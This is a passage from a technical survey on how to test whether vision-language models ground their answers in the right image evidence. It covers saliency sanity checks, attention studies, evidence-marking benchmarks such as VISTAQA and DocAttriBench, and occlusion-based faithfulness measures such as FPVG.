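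A more basic problem is that a map may miss the box and still be correct. If a model got "red" from a car outside the box, a faithful map will highlight that car. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) notes that maps pointing outside the box may be the most informative, since they can reveal that a network uses the background.

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which revealed a real fault in the network. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%. If annotators had drawn boxes around medical equipment, a test of agreement with those boxes would have counted these useful maps as misses. The improvement doesn't prove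 that every map was faithful, however.

A low score can therefore mean either that the heat map misrepresents which evidence the model used or that the model used the wrong evidence. The pointing game can't tell these two cases apart unless the tester already knows what the model used.

### Checking whether the map depends on the model

Some maps look convincing even though they have little to do with the network they supposedly explain. An edge detector, for example, neatly outlines the hydrant in any photograph but contains no information about how a network answers questions. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two checks to catch such maps.

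The first check replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. The tester makes a map from the trained network, randomizes the weights, makes a new map of the same image and compares the two. Adebayo and colleagues did this for all the weights at once, for one layer after another in a cascade, and for single layers with the rest left intact. They illustrate the reasoning with a model that has two inputs:

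f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradient for each input is its weight. If training produced weights of 3 and 0, the explanation is that only x₁ matters. With random weights of −1 and 2 instead, the explanation should change because the model has changed. A method that gives the same explanation both times is insensitive to what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) concludes that such a method cannot help debug a model.

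The second check trains another network on shuffled labels, so a picture of a hydrant may be labeled "taxi." This network can only memorize the labels, because they no longer have any systematic connection to the pictures. If its heat maps resemble those of the properly trained network, the method's maps do not reflect the relationship between images and labels that the properly trained network learned.

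In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) name two methods as insensitive to both the model and its training data. They are Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that produces sharp, detailed pictures, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those pictures by a Grad-CAM map. In an earlier experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, viewers correctly identified which of two objects was being explained in 61% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. An explanation can evidently be plausible to people and still fail a basic test of whether it describes the model.

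Passing a weight-randomization test shows only that a heat map depends on the model's weights, so it is weaker evidence than failing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed a great deal when the weights were randomized, and took this as a sign that they show what the model sees. But a map that depends on the weights could still highlight a car when the answer came from a hydrant.

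Retraining a large vision-language model on shuffled labels would take a lot of compute, but similar checks take less. *AnswerMap* tested its own method by keeping the question and changing the picture. A blank picture produced a flat map, and a different picture produced a map unrelated to the original object's position. The paper also plotted the average position of attention against the place where Qwen3-VL-4B located each object. That average barely changed from one object to another, which suggests that those attention maps contain little information about the particular question.

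### Strong attention to the right region behind wrong answers

Other studies, using different ways of extracting attention, find that it does concentrate on the evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested four models from 2023, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. For each of the 4,370 questions, they computed

attention ratio = relative attention in the evidence region ÷ average relative attention in regions of the same size

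A ratio of 1 means the evidence gets no more attention than other places. Using regions of equal size removes the advantage that large objects have in the energy score. In all four models, the average ratio was well above 1 in most layers and was similarly high whether the answer was right or wrong.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models locate small text but fail to read it. In a second experiment that supports this conclusion, they gave each model an enlarged crop of the evidence along with the original image. When the text covered less than 0.5% of the image, the crop raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 39% to 70%. When it covered at least 5%, accuracy rose only from 51% to 57%. GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, went from 66% to 76% on the smallest text, though the study has no attention maps for it.

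*Seeing but Not Believing* found the same pattern in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. It used VisualCOT, a dataset where people marked the evidence for each question. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first layer spread attention almost evenly over the image, and layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention. Layers 16 to 26 concentrated on a few patches, often the ones containing the evidence. Across the four families, the deeper layers gave evidence patches more attention than other patches even when the answer was wrong.

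Attention alone can't establish that a model perceived the evidence and then disregarded it, which is what the title *Seeing but Not Believing* suggests. A model that attends strongly to a street sign may have read the word correctly, failed to make out the letters, or read them and then written a more common word. For small text, the cropping results favor the second explanation. The paper also has an example that fits the third, in which a model shown the brand name "logitech" answered with a product that often appears next to that name in text. Highlighting the regions that the deeper layers attended to improved accuracy in all four model families, so the attention maps were useful for finding evidence. But highlighting could have helped either by making the evidence easier to read or by giving it more influence on the answer.

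Studies of other tasks report similar results. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases in which the attention is on the right object but the text gives it the wrong attribute. In *Mind's Eye*, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) found that models could locate relevant answer options in visual puzzles but failed to reason about them reliably, though the paper also lists poorly allocated attention among the causes of errors. But in *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that their measure of attention interaction around key regions was 13.1% for correct answers and 4.2% for wrong ones. The pattern that Zhang and colleagues found may therefore not hold for every task or every way of measuring attention.

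How tightly attention clusters seems even less informative than where it falls. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) counted the separate spots of high attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Across 3,090 questions, the correlation between this count and whether the answer was correct was 0.001, so a sharp red spot on a heat map is no reason to trust an answer. In a more thorough analysis, a classifier that used attention from all 32 layers of one model scored 0.725 at separating right from wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used the model's other internal activations scored 0.956.

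A test that passed every answer with strong attention on the evidence would pass many wrong answers, which isn't a flaw in itself because a wrong answer can be well grounded. But it could also pass a right answer that came from a language prior, if the model attended to the hydrant but answered "red" because hydrants are usually red. Xi and colleagues replaced learned attention weights with preset values such as random noise and found comparable or better accuracy on most datasets. If a model answers just as well without a particular set of weights, a map of those weights is poor evidence of how it got the answer.

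How much the answer depends on highly attended patches also varies. *AnswerMap* grayed out the eight most attended cells of an 8 × 8 grid and repeated questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly. On TextVQA this changed 18.8% of the answers, compared with 8.2% for random cells. On GQA it changed only 3.0%, compared with 4.5% for random cells. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) tested a model with a component that selects image regions as it reasons. Hiding the regions this component attended to lowered accuracy on V*, a test of small details, from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. Attention can mark evidence that a model needs, but this has to be shown for the particular model, task and map before attention is used to grade grounding.

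### Photographs taken by blind people

A person who cannot see a medicine label has no easy way to check whether a model read the right part of it. Visually impaired people took the photographs in the VizWiz-VQA-Grounding dataset, and many are blurry or badly framed. They come with questions and with masks that show where each answer is. In October 2026, *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (Azim, Borg and colleagues) used this dataset to test a Shapley-style method called VG-SHAP.

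The method first uses a separate segmentation program to divide the photograph into regions. It then shows the vision-language model various combinations of regions and measures how closely each answer matches the answer to the full photograph. A regression turns these similarities into a score for each region, and the highest-scoring regions form a mask that the tester can compare with the human one. A photograph of a supplement bottle had 89 regions and 2⁸⁹ possible combinations, so Azim and colleagues used 300 of them.

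| Model | Segmentation program | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | STEGO | 0.30 |
| Gemma3-4B | SAM | 0.38 |
| Gemma3-4B | Grounded SAM 2 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Grounded SAM 2 | 0.43 |

Azim and colleagues report that the models tend to answer correctly without grounding their answers in the right region. These averages don't measure how often that happens, because they include questions the models got wrong. In a preliminary sample of 50 questions, Gemma3-4B answered only 38% correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 60% correctly, so many of the poor masks could belong to wrong answers.

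The segmentation program also has a large effect on scores. Gemma3-4B's score rose from 0.30 to 0.45 with a different program and somewhat different settings. Azim and colleagues found that some segments covered only part of the relevant area, which lowered the IoU even when the answer was correct. They say they cannot yet attribute the low scores to the models.

Even with perfect segments, a low IoU would not always mean the model used the wrong evidence. If annotators outline a whole bottle and the model needs only the product name, a faithful mask would cover just the name and score poorly.

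## Can a model mark the evidence for its own answer?

A tester can ask the model to mark the evidence as part of its reply instead of computing a heat map. This works for both closed and open models, and a reader can check the mark at a glance. But the model has to produce the mark as well as the answer, so a bad mark may mean that the model used the wrong evidence or only that it had trouble writing down a location.

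### Points, boxes and masks

The simplest mark is a point. *PointArena* (2025) asks models for a pair of pixel coordinates and counts a hit if that pixel lies inside a mask that annotators drew. If the instruction covers several objects, such as all the blue cars in a picture, the model gets credit only if it puts one point on each car and gives no extra points.

A model gives a box as four numbers, and testers usually count the box as correct if its IoU with the annotators' box reaches some threshold, often 0.5. This is a stricter test than pointing. If the model's box in the earlier hydrant example were 40 pixels too far to the right instead of 50, its IoU would be 0.43, still a miss at the 0.5 threshold. But the center of that box would lie inside the annotators' box, so it would count as a hit if the model had given it as a point.

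Models also use different coordinate conventions. Qwen2.5-VL gives positions in pixels, while Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 give them on a scale from 0 to 1,000. In a photograph 640 pixels wide, a horizontal position of 450 means pixel 450 in the first convention and pixel 288 in the second. A tester who assumes the wrong convention will score a correct location for the hydrant as a miss.

Most general-purpose models cannot output a mask. Some specialized models write a marker in their text, and a separate decoder turns the model's internal state at that marker into a mask. The alternative is to pair an ordinary model with a segmentation program. The model writes a phrase such as "red fire hydrant," and the program outlines whatever it matches to the phrase. The score then depends on both the model and the program.

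### Finding an object that the instruction describes

*PointArena* includes Point-Bench, a set of 982 pictures with instructions such as "Point to the leftmost tree in the image." Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoPoint Better Pointing for VLMs with Grounding Tokens*, compare people with models available by March 2026:

| Point-Bench success rate | People | MolmoPoint-8B | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
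|---|---|---|---|
| Parts with a function, such as a handle | 92.3% | 85.9% | 72.7% |
| Positions | 83.6% | 76.9% | 70.3% |
| Open-ended reasoning | 87.8% | 77.2% | 71.0% |
| Places relative to a point already marked | 86.3% | 39.0% | 41.0% |
| Counting | 95.6% | 74.5% | 59.2% |
| Average | 89.1% | 70.7% | 62.8% |

MolmoPoint-8B scores close to people on instructions about parts and positions, but far below them when the instruction refers to a mark in the picture instead of naming something. The absolute scores would probably be higher on ordinary instructions, because the annotators kept an instruction only if at most one of three models succeeded on it.

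In Point-Bench, a model answers by pointing, for example to the tallest building, and there is no separate statement for the point to support. Marking evidence adds a step, because the model must answer a question and also identify which part of the image determines the answer. If the question is whether the hydrant is taller than the mailbox, the answer is "yes" or "no," and the evidence is both objects.

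TreeBench, one such test, has 405 multiple-choice questions with evidence boxes. According to Nasr Azadani and colleagues, it reports accuracy and average IoU separately, so readers can't tell how often a model both answers a question correctly and locates the evidence for it.

### Answers and boxes on document pages

*DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) checks both the answer and the evidence for each question. Its test set has 10,535 questions about scanned documents, web pages, slides and reports. A model has to answer each question and draw a box around the paragraph, table or picture that supports the answer.

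They did not have people draw the evidence regions. A layout program first divided each page into elements. They then covered one element at a time and recorded how much less probable the correct answer became for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The measure is perplexity, which is low when a model gives the answer's words a high probability:

element's score = log(perplexity with the element covered) − log(perplexity with the full page)

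If covering a table doubles the perplexity, the table scores log 2, or 0.69. The element with the highest score became the evidence region, and questions were dropped if that score was below 0.1 or too close to the second-highest. The reference evidence is therefore the element that one particular model depended on most. It mostly agrees with human judgment. Three people marked the evidence for samples from each source, and the match after filtering was above 95% for some sources.

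Qwen3-VL-32B, the best model without extra training, gave a correct answer with a correct box on about a quarter of the questions. The box score in this table is F1, which combines the share of the model's boxes that were correct with the share of evidence regions it found. The last column is the product of the first two and estimates how often the answer and the box would both be right if they were independent.

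| Qwen3-VL-32B | Answer accuracy | Box F1 | Both right | Both right if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 72.9% | 41.8% | 29.3% | 30.5% |
| Web pages (VisualMRC) | 68.2% | 56.7% | 36.6% | 38.7% |
| Slides (SlideVQA) | 73.2% | 30.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Long documents (LongDocURL) | 51.6% | 47.4% | 24.9% | 24.5% |

The last two columns nearly match. If this model had to find the right paragraph to answer, and its boxes showed what it had found, correct boxes should be more common among correct answers. The comparison is rough because F1 is not exactly the share of questions with a correct box. Scoring errors could also hide a real link between correct boxes and correct answers. A text-matching rule may reject a correct answer that is worded unusually, and a tight box around one table cell is marked wrong when the evidence region is the whole table.

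### VISTAQA and its joint score

Nasr Azadani and colleagues released VISTAQA in May 2026 to score the answer and the evidence together. It has 1,157 questions of six types: identifying things, describing their attributes, reading text, judging positions, counting and comparing. The pictures show indoor and outdoor scenes, traffic, robot workspaces, science diagrams and geometric figures.

In 314 items, the question is about something that is not in the picture or cannot be determined from it. The correct response is to say so and mark nothing. The other 843 items have at least one mask, and about 30% of those have two or more.

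A language model, Qwen2.5-14B, scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its scores agreed well with human ones on a sample of 250 responses. The mask score runs from 0 to 1. When there are several masks, the scoring program pairs the model's masks with the annotators' masks to get the highest total IoU, then divides that total by the larger of the two mask counts. If there are three hydrants and a model outlines two of them perfectly, it scores 2/3. If it outlines all three perfectly and adds a mailbox, it scores 3/4. On an item with no valid evidence, a model scores 1 if it draws no masks and 0 otherwise.

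The joint score, called GROVE, is the geometric mean of the two, after raising any score below 0.1 to 0.1:

GROVE for one item = √(max(answer score, 0.1) × max(mask score, 0.1))

Without the floor, a wrong answer would reduce the product to zero, however good the mask was. An item with a wrong answer and a perfect mask instead scores √(0.1 × 1) = 0.32, as does one with a correct answer and a useless mask. If both are wrong, the item scores 0.1. A model's overall score is the average across items.

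Suppose two models are each tested on 100 items. Each model answers 50 correctly and draws 50 perfect masks, and its other 50 masks miss completely. Each therefore has an accuracy of 50% and an average IoU of 50%.

| Result on an item | GROVE | Items for model A | Items for model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, perfect mask | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Right answer, useless mask | 0.32 | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong answer, perfect mask | 0.32 | 0 | 50 |
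| Wrong answer, useless mask | 0.1 | 50 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.55** | **0.32** |

Unlike separate averages, GROVE can distinguish these models. If correct answers and good masks overlapped only by chance, the score would be 0.43.

Because of the floor, a model that gets everything wrong scores 0.10, and one that answers every question correctly but never draws a useful mask scores 0.32. UGround-7B, a specialized segmentation model, scored 11.8 out of 100 although its accuracy was 1% and its average mask score was 7%. The square root also raises the scores of answers with mediocre masks, so a correct answer with a mask score of 0.5 gets 0.71.

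Nasr Azadani and colleagues tested 14 systems. The five highest scores went to general-purpose models paired with SAM3, a segmentation program from 2025 that outlines objects described in text:

| System, each paired with SAM3 | Answer accuracy | Average mask score | GROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Thinking | 61.0% | 42.0% | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 53.2% | 39.9% | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.7% | 36.0% | 42.7 |
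| GPT-5.4 | 53.5% | 39.3% | 41.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 62.3% | 35.0% | 39.6 |

The best specialized model, VRT-RL, scored 29.0. The paired systems scored lowest on the position and comparison tasks. GPT-5.4-Thinking scored about 39 on each, compared with 54 on identification.

GPT-5.4-Thinking's joint score of 45.5 falls short of 100 mostly because of weak answers and weak masks. With an accuracy of 61.0% and an average mask score of 42.0%, it could score at most about 55, even if all its good masks went with correct answers. Nasr Azadani and colleagues explain the low joint scores by saying that correct answers and accurate masks often fall on different items, but such mismatches could account for at most nine or ten points of the gap. The scores alone don't establish that explanation. If every mask were either perfect or useless and the overlap with correct answers were random, the joint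 score would be about 44, close to the actual 45.5.

The ranking of the 14 systems stayed the same when the researchers lowered the floor, and when they replaced the geometric mean with a harmonic mean or a simple product. The formula is therefore unlikely to have caused any surprising result in the table.

### Why did the system with the best answers come last?

Gemini-3-Flash had the highest accuracy of the five systems but the lowest joint score. Separating the items with evidence from those without shows why.

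| System, each paired with SAM3 | Accuracy, evidence present | Mask score, evidence present | Accuracy, no evidence | Drew no mask, no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Thinking | 69.2% | 32.6% | 39.2% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.2% | 28.4% | 55.7% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.1% | 28.7% | 61.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.1% | 33.1% | 25.2% | 55.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.3% | 13.8% | 40.8% | 92.0% |

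On items with evidence, the Gemini pairing had the best answers and by far the worst masks. On items without evidence, it correctly drew nothing 92% of the time, but only 41% of its answers said that the thing was absent or that the question couldn't be answered from the picture. So on at least half of these items, it drew no mask but still gave a wrong answer.

The pairing of Gemini with SAM3 appears to return no mask often, either because Gemini gives SAM3 no phrase or because SAM3 finds nothing that matches the phrase. In both cases, the system would get full credit on the 314 items where the correct response is no mask and no credit on many of the others. Those 314 items account for about 71% of the Gemini pairing's total mask score, compared with 43% for GPT-5.4-Thinking.

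Empty masks distort the other averages too. A program that never drew anything would average a mask score of 27%, because 314 of the 1,157 items call for no mask. All nine specialized models scored below that. An empty mask is also weak evidence that a model detected that the evidence was missing. Across all 14 systems, 36.5% of responses to the no-evidence items had an empty mask, and about three in five of those responses also gave a wrong answer.

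Without the no-evidence items, GPT-5.4-Thinking still leads, with a joint score of 44.7, but GPT-5.4 rises from fourth to second and Qwen3-VL-4B falls from second to fourth. Gemini remains last, at 33.5, because of masks it did not draw rather than how the no-evidence items are counted.

SAM3 may be limiting every system in the table. While building the benchmark, Nasr Azadani and colleagues found that SAM3 often failed to pick out a particular object from a text description. If a model writes "the hydrant nearest the taxi" and SAM3 outlines a different hydrant, the model gets a poor mask score even though it identified the evidence correctly. Apart from Gemini, the paired systems all have mask scores between 28% and 33% where evidence is present, although their accuracies range from 52% to 69%. A limit set by SAM3 would produce such a narrow range of mask scores, though it could also be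 a coincidence.

A simple control would be to have people write the best phrase they can for each item, give those phrases to SAM3, and score the masks. If careful human phrases also produced scores near 30%, we could learn little from the table about the vision-language models. Without such a control, it is safer to read the joint scores as grades for each model together with SAM3. SAM3 may also bias the scores upward, because it proposed some of the masks that the annotators refined.

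### Does the evidence support what the model said?

GROVE compares a model's mask with the annotators' mask. In *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether the objects a model marks in aerial and satellite images support its own answer. If a picture has ten storage tanks and the model says "ten" but marks nine, its boxes could score very well on the usual measures without supporting the answer.

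Their rules use the number of relevant objects inside the model's boxes. An object counts as inside if the center of its annotated box lies within any box the model drew.

- "Yes, there is a ship" needs at least one marked ship, and "no" needs none.
- A count needs exactly that many marked objects. If the model says "three airplanes" and marks three, the evidence supports the answer even if there are really four.
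- "There are more tennis courts than basketball courts" needs more marked tennis courts than marked basketball courts.

The reported score is the share of correct answers that the marked objects support. It excludes questions that ask whether something is present when it isn't, because there is nothing to mark. In October 2026, scores for seven open models ranged from 49.2% for GeoChat, a model for aerial images, to 94.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

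That top figure is surprising because Qwen3-VL-8B's boxes matched only 10% of the annotated objects at an IoU threshold of 0.5. One reason is that a single ship is enough to support "yes" in a harbor full of ships. Another may be the rule about centers, which accepts very loose boxes. A model that always drew one box around the whole picture would cover every object, so all of its correct answers would count as supported. A high score therefore shows that the boxes are consistent with the answer, but they may be too large to be informative.

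Marks are least likely to match the answer by accident on counting questions. Qwen3-VL-8B's marks agreed with its stated count on 72.4% of these questions, but the count was both correct and matched by the marks on only 50.7%. On more than a fifth of the questions, the model gave a wrong number and marked exactly that many objects. These mistakes are coherent, and the marks help a user check them. For example, a user who sees three marked airplanes can look for the fourth.

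A score computed only over correct answers can also make a weak model look better than it is. Ferret-7B answered 31% of all the questions correctly, and InternVL3-8B answered 77%. Among correct answers, Ferret had the higher support rate, 76.8% against 59.1%. But InternVL3 gave answers that were both correct and supported for 40.8% of all the questions in the evidence test, against 27.6% for Ferret. Reporting this share alongside the support rate keeps readers from mistaking the weaker model for the stronger one.

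Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Heat*, turn the same kind of ratio around. For infrared pictures, which record heat, they define

hidden-failure rate = 1 − (correct answers with acceptable evidence ÷ all correct answers)

Each model here gives its evidence as text, naming an object, its place in the picture and the heat pattern that supports the answer. Two other models judge whether this evidence is acceptable. Across 11 models in August 2026, the hidden-failure rate averaged 36.9% and ranged from 4.3% for GPT-5.5 to 87.8% for the small InternVL3-1B.

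The strict definition of evidence accounts for some of these failures. The rate was highest, at 49%, for questions about the type of scene, and lowest, at 13%, for questions about heat itself. A person could reasonably recognize a street in an infrared picture from the shapes of the buildings, but an explanation that cites shapes and no heat pattern may fail. GPT-5.5's excellent result may partly reflect bias toward its own answers, since it was also one of the two judges. *Composition, Not Conversation* measured this bias in 11 open models and found that every one favored its own answers, by 2.6 percentage points on average. Huang and colleagues limit the problem by requiring both judges to agree, and on 48 items the verdicts matched human ones well.

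*Composition, Not Conversation* reports the widest gap between answering correctly and also identifying the evidence. It uses photographs divided into layers, one for the background and one for each object. In one test, a model sees the whole picture and every numbered layer, answers a question and lists the layers that support its answer. Eleven open models averaged 58.7% on answers, but only 9.0% when the list also had to be correct. Gemini-3.7-Flash, tested in September 2026, scored 88.3% on answers and 47.4% when the list also had to be correct.

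The list must match the annotators' list exactly, which explains much of the gap for Gemini. About 97% of the layers it cited were right, but it cited only 77% of those it should have, so its typical error was leaving layers out. Only 57% of the layers the open models cited were right, and some of their lists included layers that did not exist.

These results also allow a cleaner comparison than the one above for documents. Gemini-3.7-Flash answered correctly 91% of the time when it listed exactly the right layers and 85% of the time when it did not. For the open models combined, the figures are 64% and 58%. Listing exactly the right layers therefore only weakly predicts a correct answer, and even this small difference may arise because questions that need only one layer are easier both to answer and to list layers for.

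### Could the problem just be writing coordinates?

MolmoPoint marks a point by selecting one of the patches it received from the vision encoder, then a smaller patch inside it, then one of nine positions inside the smaller patch, so it doesn't have to turn the position into numbers. This locates a point to within about 5 pixels.

Clark and colleagues compared this method with a similar model, Molmo2-8B, that writes coordinates as text. Selecting patches instead raised the Point-Bench score from 68.7% to 70.7%. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding controls in detailed screenshots, two versions trained on the same screenshot data scored 52.3% with written coordinates and 60.2% with selected patches. When the researchers gave the models more image patches than were used in training, the scores of models that write coordinates fell below 10%, while MolmoPoint's rose slightly. The models that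 write coordinates presumably took in at least as much visual detail as before but could no longer convert it into coordinates.

The wording of the prompt also affects scores. In *PointArena*, asking Gemini-2.5-Flash to reason step by step before pointing lowered its Point-Bench score from 46.8% to 30.9% on the same images.

De Grandis and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B for 24 hours on examples from the training split of DocAttriBench. On the scanned documents, its box score rose from 14.6% to 75.3%, while its answer accuracy fell from 67.7% to 61.9%. If most of its earlier answers had relied on the wrong part of the page, correcting that should have made them more accurate. It seems more likely that the model learned what kind of box the benchmark counts as correct, for example one around a whole paragraph instead of a single number. A low box score from a model without such training is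 therefore poor evidence that its answers are ungrounded.

But difficulty with coordinates can't be the whole explanation. The models in *Composition, Not Conversation* cited numbered layers instead of coordinates, and the open ones still got most of their lists wrong. Keeping track of numbered layers is a separate skill, as the citations of nonexistent layers show, but it doesn't require measuring a position.

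Sometimes the model really can't find the object. *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on crowded pictures in which the target object has an average of about 48 others of its kind around it. One question might concern "the plant whose pot is vertically striped with yellow and white." When the researchers marked the object in the picture instead of describing it, accuracy rose by about 15.5 percentage points on average. Neither version required the models to write a location, so trouble with coordinates can't explain their difficulty with the described objects. Some of the gain may come from not having to interpret a long description, but interpreting it is part of finding the object. If one of these models drew a box around the wrong plant, the box could accurately show which plant the model had mistaken for the right one.

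Asking for evidence may also interfere with the answer. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, the effect was small. The open models' average accuracy was 60.4% with the picture alone and 58.7% when they also saw the layers and had to cite them. Boxes may be more disruptive for some models. On one part of DocAttriBench, InternVL2.5-38B answered only 5.8% of questions correctly when it also had to draw a box, compared with 36.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version. A larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at reading a page, so a formatting failure seems a plausible cause. A tester can check by asking the same questions with and without the request for a box.

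A well-grounded model can thus score poorly because of how it is asked to mark the evidence. A fair test would offer more than one format, such as choosing among numbered regions as well as drawing a box, and would report the score from random guessing in each. A random guess among four regions is right a quarter of the time, while a random box almost never reaches an IoU of 0.5.

### Finding the evidence after choosing the answer

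Accurate marks can also mislead. De Grandis and colleagues tested whether models drew better boxes when they also had to answer the question, when they only had to draw the box, or when they were given the correct answer first. Averaged over the seven parts of the test, Qwen3-VL-32B's box score was 40% when it also had to answer, 44% when it drew a box from the question alone, and 47% when it was given the answer. Supplying the answer raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 21.1% to 29.1%, and it improved the scores of 11 of the 15 models that had no special training in marking evidence.

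In the third version, the model was given the answer, so it could search the page for matching words and draw a box around them. Its boxes were at least as good as those it drew for its own answers. A correct box therefore does not show whether the model got its answer from the evidence or got it elsewhere and looked for support afterward.

Guo and colleagues asked GeoChat and GeoGround for the answer in one request and the boxes in another. The second request did not include the answer, so the boxes were not a report of how the model had reached it. The boxes still supported 49% of GeoChat's correct answers and 63% of GeoGround's.

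Written evidence has the same weakness, because it can improve without any change in how the model chose its answer. Huang and colleagues built a feedback loop in which a model's explanation is critiqued and rewritten while the answer stays fixed. In a test with four small models, the loop raised the share of correct answers with acceptable evidence from about 88% to 94%.

Asking for the box before the answer helps only a little. A box drawn first, or a crop taken during reasoning, can't have been fitted to a finished answer, but the model can still answer without using the marked region. The question about the hydrant names the object to mark, so a model could draw a perfect box and then answer "red" just because hydrants are usually red.

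## Does the answer change when the evidence is covered?

Covering the hydrant and asking the question again is a more direct test than asking for a bounding box, because a model that relied on the hydrant should no longer give the same answer. The opposite test covers everything except the hydrant, and a model that relied only on the hydrant should then answer as it did before.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

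A tester can score both tests by how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. DeYoung and colleagues proposed the two scores in 2020 for models that work with text, and Reich and colleagues write them for images as:

sufficiency = P(answer, whole image) − P(answer, evidence only)

comprehensiveness = P(answer, whole image) − P(answer, everything but the evidence)

"Answer" here means whatever the model answered when it saw the whole image, right or wrong. A well-grounded model should have a sufficiency score near 0 and a high comprehensiveness score. (The first name is easy to misread, since a low sufficiency score means that the evidence was sufficient.)

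| Probability of "red" | Whole image | Hydrant only | Hydrant hidden | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the hydrant | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Model that ignores the image | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The model that ignores the image gets a perfect sufficiency score, slightly better than the model that uses it. Changing the image never affects the first model's answer, so that model passes any test that only requires the answer to stay the same. It fails on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the answer changes when the evidence is covered.

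Averaging each score over a whole dataset can hide such a model, because the averages don't show whether the two properties occur on the same questions. Reich and colleagues examined UpDn, a 2018 question-answering model. On many questions, the probability of its answer fell by less than one percentage point when only the relevant objects remained, but also by less than 20 points when those objects were removed.

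You also can't tell from a change in probability whether the answer changed. If "red" falls from 0.410 to 0.405 while "orange" rises from 0.40 to 0.42, the model's answer changes to "orange," although the sufficiency score is only 0.005. But if "red" falls from 0.95 to 0.50 and no other answer becomes more likely than it, the answer is still "red." Reich and colleagues found both kinds of case.

### Requiring both behaviors on the same question

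Their own measure, Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding (FPVG), uses the answers themselves. The model answers each question three times: with everything in the image, with only the relevant objects, and with only irrelevant ones. The question passes if

answer(everything) = answer(relevant only), and answer(everything) ≠ answer(irrelevant only)

Four sets of answers to the hydrant question show how the rule works:

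| Everything | Hydrant only | No hydrant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | "Red" | "Yellow" | Pass |
| "Red" | "Red" | "Red" | Fail |
| "Red" | "Orange" | "Yellow" | Fail |
| "Orange" | "Orange" | "Gray" | Pass |

In the second row, the model didn't need the hydrant to reach its answer. In the third, it apparently needed something else as well, perhaps the red car. The last row passes even though the answer is wrong, because FPVG scores grounding separately from correctness.

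The models in this comparison received each image as a list of objects from a detection program, so Reich and colleagues could delete objects from the list without painting over any pixels. With one detection program, the average list had 91 objects, of which 5 counted as relevant and 62 as irrelevant. A relevant object had to overlap an annotated one with an IoU above 0.5. An object that covered more than a quarter of an annotated one did not count as irrelevant, which kept most of the evidence out of the third condition.

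The test requires a model to keep its answer when it is given only the relevant objects and to change it when those objects are covered. The second requirement is much harder to meet. On a smaller version of GQA, UpDn met the first on about 78% of the questions and both on 17.5%.

Reich and colleagues compared models from 2018 to 2022 on GQA. OSCAR+ is a transformer trained on large collections of images and text. VLR is a symbolic system that looks up its answers in a graph of the scene, a design that favors grounding over accuracy.

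| Model | Detection program | Accuracy | Questions that passed FPVG | Correct answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR+ | VinVL | 70.5% | 26.4% | 29% |
| UpDn | VinVL | 65.2% | 33.2% | 37% |
| MMN | Detectron2 | 68.5% | 28.2% | 32% |
| VLR | Detectron2 | 57.3% | 36.2% | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. Among the questions that FPVG could test, OSCAR+ was right on 70.0% and both right and passing on 20.4%, so 29% of its correct answers passed (20.4 ÷ 70.0). For VLR, the share is 43% (24.6 ÷ 57.4). VLR therefore gave more answers that were both correct and grounded by this test, even though it got fewer questions right. With every relevant object removed, OSCAR+ still answered 50% of the questions correctly.

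Reich and colleagues warn against comparing models that use different detection programs, as OSCAR+ and VLR do. Switching UpDn from Detectron2 to VinVL raised its pass rate from 25.4% to 33.2%. OSCAR+ used VinVL, so the difference in programs is unlikely to explain VLR's lead. The less accurate model also passes more often in the table's pairs that share a program.

### Well-grounded answers that fail

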